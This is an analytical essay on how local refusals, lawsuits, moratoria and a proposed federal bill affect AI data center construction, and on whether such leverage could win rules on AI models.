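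In June the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It said the military relied on Grok, xAI's chatbot, including in operations against Iran, and claimed the federal government could end a citizen's lawsuit on its own authority. Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim on October 19, 2026. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law. She also found the government's national security concerns irrelevant to the case, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

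On October 30 she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the NAACP had standing and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the request for a shutdown was still pending.

xAI has meanwhile kept running the turbines. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Counting one violation a day from December 18, 2025, when xAI had finished installing the original 27, the total by October 30 would be about $39 million. That is 0.2% of the $20 billion that xAI has said it will invest in Southaven, although a judge could count several violations a day. An order to shut down would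 cost the company far more, since the original turbines alone supply at least 495 MW.

The lawsuit may already have had some effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, xAI said in August it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant. The replacement could take at least a year. If it happens, people in Southaven may get cleaner air, and xAI will have more electricity than before.

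The October 19 ruling is the most valuable part of the case for anyone worried about a government and an AI company acting together, because a private organisation could still take the company to court even though Mississippi had declined to require permits and the federal government had taken the company's side. But a judge who won't consider Grok's military value in deciding whether to protect the turbines also won't shut them down because of its military use.

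### The Prince William Digital Gateway

In December 2023, after a public hearing that ran for more than 24 hours, the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, voted narrowly to rezone about 2,100 acres next to the Manassas National Battlefield Park. The developers QTS and Compass planned as many as 37 data centers there.

A homeowners' association and nearby residents sued, and in August 2025 Judge Kimberly Irving declared the rezonings void from the start because the county had not given the legally required newspaper notice of the hearing. The developers appealed.

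A county that loses a rezoning over a badly timed advertisement, even after a long hearing, can usually advertise again, hold another hearing and take the same vote. In Prince William, though, a different board would take the second vote. The supervisors had approved the rezonings in the last weeks of their term, after voters had chosen a new chair, Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed the project.

Bennon and Wilson note that opponents of public works need only delay a project until the next election. In Prince William, the outgoing board tried to settle the matter after the election, but the procedural defect gave opponents a way to reopen it. The ruling could therefore change the outcome and not just the paperwork. A similar complaint about procedure failed in Saline Township, partly because it came too late.

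### Indigenous consultation and consent

The strongest duty to consult in international standards concerns Indigenous peoples. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on governments to consult them in good faith to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means given without coercion, and "informed" means given with knowledge of the relevant facts. The declaration isn't binding in itself, and governments disagree about whether a people that withholds consent can stop the project.

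Canadian courts have mostly held that the duty to consult First Nations doesn't give them a veto. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court held that governments must consult when a decision might harm Aboriginal rights, and must consult more deeply when the claim is stronger or the potential harm greater. It also held that the duty gives a First Nation no veto while its claim remains unproven. The duty falls on the government, not the company proposing the project.

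Canadian courts enforce the duty to consult First Nations. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline expansion, finding that officials had done little more than take notes of First Nations' concerns. The government consulted again and approved the project in 2019. The consultation delayed the pipeline and improved some of the terms, but the courts upheld the second approval and the pipeline opened in 2024.

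Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta raised a similar complaint about Wonder Valley, a 7.5 GW data center campus that the investor Kevin O'Leary proposed near Grande Prairie in December 2024. In an open letter to Premier Danielle Smith in January 2025, Chief Sheldon Sunshine objected that the province was promoting the project on the Nation's traditional territory without having consulted the Nation. He was also worried about the project's water use.

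The government had backed the project before consulting, so by then consultation had changed neither the outcome nor the paperwork. A province can say that its legal duty to consult arises only when it considers a particular approval, such as a water licence. By that stage the developer may have a site, investors and the premier's support, and the Nation is negotiating over conditions. Consultation that late is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be "prior".

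An Indigenous government has a stronger position on land it governs, where it can refuse a lease as any landowner could. Some campaigners want tribes to use that power together, and three groups, including the Indigenous Environmental Network, have called for a three-year moratorium on data centers on tribal lands in the United States, according to the AI Now Institute.

### Iver and Cerrillos

English courts have looser rules than American federal courts on who can sue. A campaign group with a genuine interest in a planning decision can usually challenge it without showing that the decision will injure one of its members.

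That helped opponents of a 90 MW data center at Iver, west of London. Buckinghamshire Council had refused permission, but in July 2025 the housing secretary, Angela Rayner, overruled it. Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the environmental charity Global Action Plan went to court, arguing that ministers should have required a full environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a mistake and that the court should quash the permission.

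Foxglove is the kind of organisation the argument about AI power applies to, and it could sue without recruiting a neighbour, but it still had to argue about the environmental assessment. When a court quashes a permission like this one, the minister has to decide again and can reach the same result after a proper assessment. The concession therefore corrected a procedural error, and any lasting effect depends on the new decision. But the concession did achieve something the council's refusal had not, because ministers could overrule the council but not the court.

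In 2020 Google received environmental approval for a $200 million data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. The original plans called for about 169 litres of water a second, or nearly 4 million gallons a day, and residents organised against the project during a long drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer.

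The ruling left Google free to redo that part of the assessment. In September 2024 the company said it would restart the whole process with an air-cooled design, which uses far less water. The residents had changed the project's design more than four years after its approval. Google could make that concession without giving up the site or changing how it uses its computers, and it already had another data center operating in Santiago.

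## What refusals have stopped and what was built elsewhere

After a refusal, a developer can redesign its data center (as Google did in Cerrillos), move it, sue, or give up. Only giving up takes computing capacity away from the company for good, and the best-known national tallies don't show how often developers give up.

### Data Center Watch's $130 billion

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to the *Q1 2026* report from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition. The firm counted at least 48 such projects, worth $156 billion, in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

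The firm's free summary adds blocked and delayed projects together. The firm sells its project list separately, so most readers can't check how long a project had to be held up to count as delayed, or how the firm decided that opposition was the cause. Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance* gives separate figures for the firm's first report, from 2025, of $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the ratio was the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of projects were blocked and the other $93 billion were delayed.

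A few huge campuses can dominate the dollar total. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 projects accounted for $98 billion, an average of almost $5 billion. In early 2026, opponents were reaching more projects, but the average was only about $1.7 billion.

Converting dollars into computing capacity is also difficult. *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity*, from the blog Live in the Future, uses $10 million per megawatt, at which $130 billion would buy 13 GW. Abilene's estimated cost is about $38 million per megawatt, probably because it includes expensive AI chips, and at that price $130 billion would buy about 3.4 GW. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts the projects postponed over community pushback in the same quarter at 4 GW, which is closer to the smaller figure.

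### Bernstein's 38 gigawatts

*The Data Center Project Pipeline* (Dillard and Leslie 2026), from the investment research firm Bernstein, classified 32 GW of planned North American capacity, about 11% of the total, as "stranded" by local opposition in April 2026. Live in the Future reports that the figure had reached 38 GW by June, two and a half times the combined capacity of all data centers now operating in the United States.

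That comparison makes the refusals look larger than they are, because the 38 GW comes from a 338 GW pipeline that developers could not build soon even if everybody agreed. At April's pace of construction, building all of it would have taken ten years.

The growth rate is also hard to interpret. A Chinese-language summary of the April report, Dillard's *数据中心项目管道* (2026), gives monthly figures rising from 0.9 GW in April 2025 to 21.2 GW that December. Opposition did grow quickly, but a 24-fold rise in eight months may partly reflect better record-keeping. Live in the Future puts the figure at about 26 GW in June 2025, which doesn't match Bernstein's own series.

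### Between 54 and 632 moratoria

The count of 211 active local moratoria comes from the U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker, run by the hedge fund Interconnected Capital. The fund's newsletter, Interconnected, reported 55 in April 2026 and 183 in early August. Its writer built the tracker with help from Claude. *Data Center Hysteria and the Decay of America's Political System* (Karnick, 2026) reported 211 at the start of September. Karnick writes for the Heartland Institute, which opposes such restrictions, but he took the number from the tracker.

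Other counts include different things. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank whose count S&P Global reports, counted only local data center moratoria. The National League of Cities included failed attempts, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open dataset, also covers solar, wind, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. The highest count, in Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026), comes from GatherGov, a company that extracts data from the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments.

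| Who counted | When (2026) | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | 54 local moratoria |
| National League of Cities | August | 76 governments that tried a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully |
| *Moratorium Nation* | April | 148 in force, on all the technologies it covers |
| Moratorium Tracker | September | 211 active |
| GatherGov | September | 632 jurisdictions |

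Whichever count is right, it is weak evidence of how much the moratoria stopped. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, checked four Indiana counties that had adopted moratoria and found no data centers and no proposals past an early stage. They also found less than 5 MW planned in Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide pause. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data center forecasts to investors and technology companies, so they have a commercial interest in showing that cruder counts are wrong. But they name the projects they rely on, which makes their argument easier to check than most.

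### Why the totals overstate what opponents stopped

Many proposals would have failed even without a refusal. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with 300 MW due to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that satellite images showed no physical progress and that the company's website had little on it besides a contact button. Fortune (2026) reported in August that developers and other large users in Texas had asked to connect more than 474 GW to the grid, about 90% of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Nationally, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) in March that developers were actively working on only a third of the projects in the pipeline.

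Totals of refused capacity can also count the same project more than once. Large companies routinely hold land in several places so that they can switch if one site fails. Suppose a company needs one 500 MW campus, applies in four counties, and builds in the only one that agrees. Adding up the refusals would give 1.5 GW blocked, although the company built all the capacity it needed and lost only the cost of three applications.

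Some delays have nothing to do with neighbours. Of 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late, according to figures from the research firm Sightline reported by Latitude Media. The developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, but it took ten or eleven because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than expected. If residents had been protesting at the time, an outsider could easily have blamed them for the delay.

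By July 2026, BloombergNEF, another research firm, had counted 20 data centers cancelled that year. Its analyst Nathalie Limandibhratha said public opposition was a factor but not yet a major one, according to Inside Climate News. Even Bernstein, which gives the largest estimate of what opponents have held up, attributes the cancellations it expects in 2027 to shortages of power, cooling and equipment, according to The Tribune's *Data center pipeline faces construction delays, cancellations to mount through 2027*.

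Tallies of stopped projects can also be too low, because a project withdrawn quietly may never be counted. Knuhtsen and colleagues say developers increasingly withdraw proposals before the vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection.

### Where the refused projects went

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that local opposition rarely ends a well-funded project. The developer moves to a friendlier county, files a modified design, or chooses old industrial land or land outside city limits, where it needs fewer approvals. After Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, the developer changed the cooling system and continued the project outside the city.

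AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, probably xAI's expansion into Southaven. If so, the company moved a short distance to a state that did not require air permits for its gas turbines. AI Now concludes that only a federal moratorium would work, since developers can otherwise pick the neighbouring district with the weakest rules.

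The Prince William Digital Gateway is the clearest large cancellation. After the judge voided the rezonings, Compass withdrew and QTS dropped its final appeal, so neither company will build its share of the 37 data centers planned there. Live in the Future values the project at $100 billion. That is more than three quarters of Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter of 2026, so a national total could change greatly depending on whether one such project is counted as blocked, delayed or speculative. QTS has other places to build, including land in Pennsylvania that 96 households have sold it for more than $500 million, although nothing shows that it bought this land to replace the Virginia site.

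To measure displacement, rather than trace a handful of projects, a researcher would have to match each refused site to the same company's later applications, which may be under another name, and estimate what the company would have built at the second site anyway. Live in the Future acknowledges that Bernstein's stranded capacity includes projects that moved. Karnick cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while two thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Urban opposition might have pushed developers out, but they also want cheap land and power.

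The best aggregate evidence is indirect. Over the six months to June 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its year-end forecast of the capacity that the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1%. Its forecast for data centers that other firms build and lease out changed by less than 5%. If refusals had been stopping buildings that were about to open, the forecasts should have changed more. But a project that a county refuses in 2026 would probably have opened in 2028 or later, so any loss would not show up yet.

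### Narayanan's five to ten hours

Suppose none of the blocked projects moved. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would then delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The figure appears in a post by Andy Masley, a blogger who has spent much of the past two years disputing claims about the environmental damage from AI. Masley worries about risks from advanced AI but thinks the backlash against data centers does little to reduce them. He quotes the result without the working, but a simple calculation gives a number of the same size:

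1. Suppose the world starts the year with 100 units of AI computing capacity and triples it to 300, adding 200.
2. The state that imposes the ban would have hosted 0.15% of the new capacity, or 0.3 units. The world therefore ends the year with 299.7 units, 0.1% short.
3. Capacity that triples every year grows by about 0.0125% an hour, so the world makes up the missing 0.1% in about 8 hours.

The delay depends heavily on the state's share but hardly at all on the growth rate. If capacity doubled each year instead of tripling, the delay would be about 9.5 hours.

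| State's share of the world's new capacity | Part that companies build elsewhere on time | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | None | 8 hours |
| 2% | None | 4.5 days |
| 15% | None | 5 weeks |
| 15% | 80% | 1 week |

North America had about 59 GW of data centers under construction in April 2026, according to Bernstein, and 0.15% of that is less than 90 MW. The smallest New York proposal that the Rockefeller Institute describes is twice that size. So Narayanan's estimate looks low for New York, unless most of the state's proposals were never going to be built or he also allows for AI progress depending on researchers and ideas as well as computers. The table ignores the role of researchers and ideas, so its delays are probably too long. For Maine, 8 hours may be too high.

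Narayanan is measuring the speed of the whole field, but a town's bargaining power depends on what one company stands to lose, so even a much larger estimate would not show how much power the town has. A ban that hardly slows AI can still be a serious threat to one builder. If a state froze a campus that one company had nearly finished, AI progress as a whole might slip by a few days, while that company lost a year's income from the site and fell behind its rivals. The company might concede a lot to avoid that.

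### Have opponents reached a training site?

Masley thinks restricting one of the campuses used to train frontier models would matter more. He estimates there are about a dozen and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has blocked one yet.

Most of the evidence supports him. Neither Saline Township's refusal nor the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI has stopped a campus. OpenAI has reportedly dropped plans to expand further with Oracle at Abilene, but TechStory links that to chips improving faster than anyone can put up buildings for them, not to local opposition.

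The difficult case is Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus that STACK is developing for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle planned to run it entirely on gas, and Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct what went wrong from regulatory filings:

1. In November 2025 the project applied for air permits for two separate gas plants. Each promised to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.
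2. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the state environment department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision to July.
3. The same month, the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross land it manages.
4. In April, staff at the federal energy regulator FERC objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the pipeline. Oracle then withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which should emit only about 37 tons a year but still need the gas.
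5. In May, FERC opened a full review of the pipeline. The pipeline company has since told it under oath that there is no workable alternative route.

SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, but in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

Masley is narrowly right, because no model was training at Jupiter and the campus might also have served users. But Jupiter is one of seven Stargate sites in the United States, and OpenAI will need new campuses to train its future models. Officials have probably delayed one of them, with help from organised residents.

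None of the decisive refusals at Jupiter came from a town council. The Land Office had leverage because the pipeline needed its particular strip of land, just as the Piedmont line in Maryland needed the farmers' land. The office could still lose, because a full FERC certificate lets a pipeline company condemn land along its route, including state-owned land, as the Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021).

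### When moving was expensive

How much a company loses by moving depends on what it has already secured. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as serious once it has at least two of three things: land, a power source and permits. Before that point, when most refusals happen, a developer loses little by leaving. The researchers say opponents rarely slow a funded project that is already under way, but often stop one that is still only a plan.

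After that point, moving can delay a project by years. New grid connections take 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, and some essential equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data center takes one to three years to build. A company can move its chips to another building, but not its grid connection or approved pipeline. Oracle has stayed in New Mexico despite its trouble there, which suggests that starting again would set it back more than waiting, or that it expects to beat the 2029 forecast.

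Moving also becomes harder if the places that usually welcome data centers stop doing so. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's grid, which Interconnected counts as a statewide pause. Morgan Stanley expects the audit to disrupt schedules temporarily but not to reduce demand much. The same month, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had put data centers into a fast-track approval programme, signed an order restricting them. A refusal in another state matters much more to a company that had planned to move to Texas or Pennsylvania instead.

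A town therefore has its best chance to refuse a project when the developer can most easily go elsewhere. Once leaving would be expensive, the people who can still delay the project are more likely to work for a utility, an environmental agency or a state land office.

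## Whether local bargaining power becomes control over AI companies

Anyone who can hold up a data center, such as a town council or a state land office, can ask for something in return for letting it proceed. Whether such vetoes check AI power depends on what they ask for. They can ask for terms about the site, such as quieter fans or a payment to the town, or join others in pressing for national rules about data centers. They could also ask for terms about AI itself, such as outside testing of a company's models or limits on who it can sell them to. Opponents have won many concessions about sites and a few national ones about data centers, but apparently none about AI.

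### What opponents have obtained

| What the term concerns | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| One site | A $10 million investment, water protection and a dismantling fund in Saline Township; an air-cooled design in Cerrillos; a bond behind the developer's promises on jobs and taxes in Perry |
| Data centers nationally | The Ratepayer Protection Pledge; a federal law on grid costs; promises by Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments |
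| AI models and their use | No known example |

The terms Saline Township got could apply to any large building, and they bind the developer, Related Digital, not OpenAI, which will use the computers. Politicians who take up residents' complaints tend to ask for similar terms. In August 2026 Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia visited a proposed OpenAI site and then called for a statewide moratorium. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), he would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, don't pollute, and involve no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. The same conditions would apply to a data center that stored bank records.

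The technology industry is willing to offer many of these terms itself. The day after the November elections, the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, urged Democrats in Congress to make data center operators pay for their electricity, disclose their water use and provide benefits to their neighbors, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. Since the industry's allies are proposing these rules, they would probably cost the companies much less than the companies gain by building.

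Nationally, opponents have made the most progress on electricity bills. In his 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump promised to make major technology companies pay for the new power plants their data centers need, the energy news outlet Heatmap reported. The companies' voluntary commitment, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, followed in March. The White House added nearly 200 signatories in July, according to *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026).

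The House then tried to write the idea into law, passing the Ratepayer Protection Act in September by 417 votes to 3. The bill would have required state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need, but regulators could still have rejected the rule. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, which got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

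A stronger version passed after the elections as part of a larger energy law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* reports that FERC, the federal energy regulator, has 90 days to revise its pricing policy so that data centers pay the transmission costs they cause. Utilities cannot pass the extra retail costs on to other customers. Press accounts differ on which data centers the law covers. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives a 20 MW threshold for the Senate's version, while Coin Insider says the transmission rules set no threshold and leave FERC to define which ones qualify.

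A voluntary pledge became a binding law in nine months, which shows that the backlash has influence in Washington. The law protects households from higher bills, but it also speeds up approvals for data centers and power plants, exempts more federal actions from environmental review and makes some permits harder to challenge in court. Opponents therefore have fewer ways to delay future projects.

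It's hard to prove that nobody has won a term about AI models, because some agreements between developers and local governments are confidential. But a council that had won one would have strong reason to announce it.

### Why a town asks for a sound wall

Suppose a company wants to build in a small town, and the town has the legal right to refuse. The company's cheapest alternative is to move, which would cost $400 million, so it would be better off accepting any demand that costs it less than that. The town could ask for a sound wall, a new water plant and a school, which together would cost $100 million. Or it could ask the company to let independent experts test its next model before release, which would delay the model by a month. If the model would earn $12 billion a year, the delay would cost up to $1 billion, and the company would rather move.

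Now suppose the company needs three such towns, and all three insist on the testing promise. The promise costs $1 billion however many towns ask for it, whereas the company has to pay for a sound wall in each town. Moving all three projects would cost $1.2 billion, so the company is better off agreeing. Towns acting together could therefore win a concession on AI that none of them could win alone.

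Each town still has a reason to ask for the wall instead of independent testing. If testing makes AI safer, about 340 million Americans benefit, so a town of 3,000 gets roughly 1/113,000 of that benefit, while it gets the whole benefit of the wall. A council that looks after its own residents would choose the wall even if all of them were frightened of AI, unless it trusted the other towns to hold out for testing too.

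Some people worried about AI risk have suggested adding rules on AI models to local data center bans. A county's ban would also forbid companies to supply untested models to its residents, or a ballot measure would include a sentence on frontier models. They expect the state to object, but they mainly want residents and officials to start asking what an untested model is. Even a measure that fails puts that question in front of thousands of voters.

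Many counties lack the power to pass such a clause, and a state that has that power can override the county. In states that limit a ballot initiative to a single subject, the clause could also give a developer grounds to challenge the whole measure, so residents might lose an enforceable ban by adding a clause they can't enforce. Nor could the company get its building by agreeing to test its models, since the county is banning the building anyway. A non-binding question on the same ballot would raise the same issue with much less risk.

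### What opponents object to

Councils might also ask for local terms because their residents want them. Polls mostly support this, but the answers depend a good deal on how the pollster asked.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71% of respondents opposed building AI data centers in their local area, 48% strongly. On a similarly worded question that Gallup has long asked about nuclear power plants, 53% were opposed. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their view of data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI.

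In August 2026, Heatmap's research arm, Heatmap Pro, found that 75% of 2,045 registered voters would oppose a new data center near where they live, and more than 60% would strongly oppose it. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports a 33-point swing toward opposition in a year. Embold Research ran the survey by text message and web. Its chief executive, Mike Greenfield, told Pluribus News that growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs". Masley points out that in one Heatmap poll that let opponents write as much as they liked, very few mentioned anything resembling the usual worries about advanced AI.

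The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people whether they had considered five factors: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. But when opponents explained their views in their own words, they most often mentioned "water", "resources" and "environment". So most people say they have considered AI development when a survey lists it, but few bring it up themselves.

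Noise and bills don't explain all of the opposition, though. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* cites an ABC News poll in which 72% of Americans opposed data centers in their own communities and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the United States. If people only minded having one nearby, the second figure should be much lower. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports another poll in which only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. That poll also found slightly more support than opposition for a data center nearby, 38% to 34%, so it may not be comparable with the others.

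Pollsters disagree even about how much electricity prices matter to people's views of data centers. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, was surprised to find that people weighed jobs and growth as heavily as prices. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes from new polling that many Americans care more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices.

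The election polling is also ambiguous here. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice of congressional candidate, according to MeriTalk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes voters as saying that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily. If the question combined the two, the answers can't show which one voters cared about.

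The polls are consistent with the Brookings view that data centers have become a proxy for wider unease about AI, but they don't prove it. What would satisfy opponents matters more for bargaining. If most would accept a quiet data center that didn't raise their bills, a company could win their consent without changing anything about its AI. If they would still object, local concessions won't work, and someone would have to offer them a say over the technology.

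### The bill that ties construction to AI rules

The most prominent attempt to make construction depend on AI rules is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced it on March 25. It would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes one or more laws that ensure:

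1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them, so that they are safe and don't threaten working families, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
2. Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the wealth it creates.
3. New data centers don't raise bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must have the power to approve or reject them.

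One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

The bill would change what happens when Congress does nothing. Without it, companies can build as long as they get local permission, so a deadlock in Congress favors opponents of AI rules. Under the bill, a deadlock would keep construction frozen, which would give the companies a reason to want an AI law. But a later Congress could repeal the bill, and companies could lobby for that instead. A one-line repeal would need the same majorities as an AI law and would be much simpler to write.

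The bill identifies AI sites more precisely than the Ohio caps on electricity use do. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, as AI chips often require. Work already under way would have to stop. The ban on upgrades would probably also prevent companies from installing newer chips in existing buildings. To stop companies from building abroad instead, the bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

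*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, calls the proposed moratorium a pause in the development of AI, but companies could keep running their existing data centers and training models in them. The moratorium would still be a much bigger obstacle than any local ban, because a company could not avoid it by moving to another state.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Associated Press called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), a story carried by PBS. In July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that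 a moratorium was not under consideration as a House committee prepared to vote on data center legislation.

The November elections gave a national moratorium more supporters. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. On November 17 several House Democrats called for the bill's passage, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee, and two newly elected members, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The week before, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had urged his party to back a moratorium, though he has mostly campaigned on electricity costs. An economist told Newsweek that a coalition that wants accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

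The bill expires when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump wants more data centers and would presumably veto it, so it would need two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, to override him. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the sponsors would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. They can't count on every Democrat either, since fourteen Senate Democrats voted in November for the law that speeds up approvals, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

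Congress can also pass the popular parts of the Sanders bill separately. The December law already deals with electricity bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Greg Landsman, a House Democrat from Ohio, plans a "mega data center bill" covering power costs, water, secrecy agreements and returning land after use. His proposals, as Saxena describes them, don't include rules on AI models. Each of these laws would address a real complaint but leave fewer angry voters to support the demand for AI rules, so a moratorium can force Congress to regulate AI only if its supporters refuse to settle for lower electricity bills.

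### Whether the anger helps or distracts

In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, the writer Astra Taylor and the organizer Saul Levin (2026) say they think fights over data centers are worth having whatever residents first object to. Companies can make private deals and talk directly to the president, they argue, while ordinary people can get a hearing only by blocking something the companies need. They quote the antitrust scholar Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." They add that a data center gives people somewhere to gather and meet neighbors they would otherwise never agree with.

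New Mexico offers some support for their view. When four state legislators proposed a moratorium in July 2026, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September, Deb Haaland, who went on to win the governorship, had put one in her platform, and she has promised to order it on her first day in office. Nathan Small, the House appropriations chair and an early backer of Oracle's Project Jupiter campus, now supports a pause too. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that lawmakers are considering an 18-month pause. Fear of new restrictions also contributed to a sell-off in AI-related shares after the elections, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*.

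But politicians can support the moratorium without supporting the rest of the argument. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four New Mexico legislators, thinks colleagues who supported Jupiter are now joining the cause to weaken it. The main requirement KRWG describes in the planned rules is that data centers cover their own energy costs. Taylor and Levin show that blocking buildings gets politicians' attention, but say much less about how that attention would lead to rules on AI.

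The academic Holly Buck argues in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* that a moratorium is likely to worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop, and that the left should instead work on democratic oversight of how AI develops. According to Taylor and Levin, she also warns that blocking data centers would deny poor people the benefits of AI tools. They answer that she doesn't explain how the public would win democratic oversight against companies with so much money and access. This is a fair reply, because a company that can build freely has little reason to accept oversight. But their reply holds only if opponents ask for oversight while they have something to trade, and so far they have mostly asked for other things.

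Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take a middle position, calling opposition to data centers a starting point. They want direct state regulation of AI, a tax on AI computing, publicly controlled alternatives to the companies' models, and public financing of elections to reduce the companies' political influence. These measures would limit the companies' power much more directly than a zoning vote, but their supporters have few ways to put pressure on a legislature. The data center fights could help, because they have brought thousands of people to public meetings and shown politicians that voters care.

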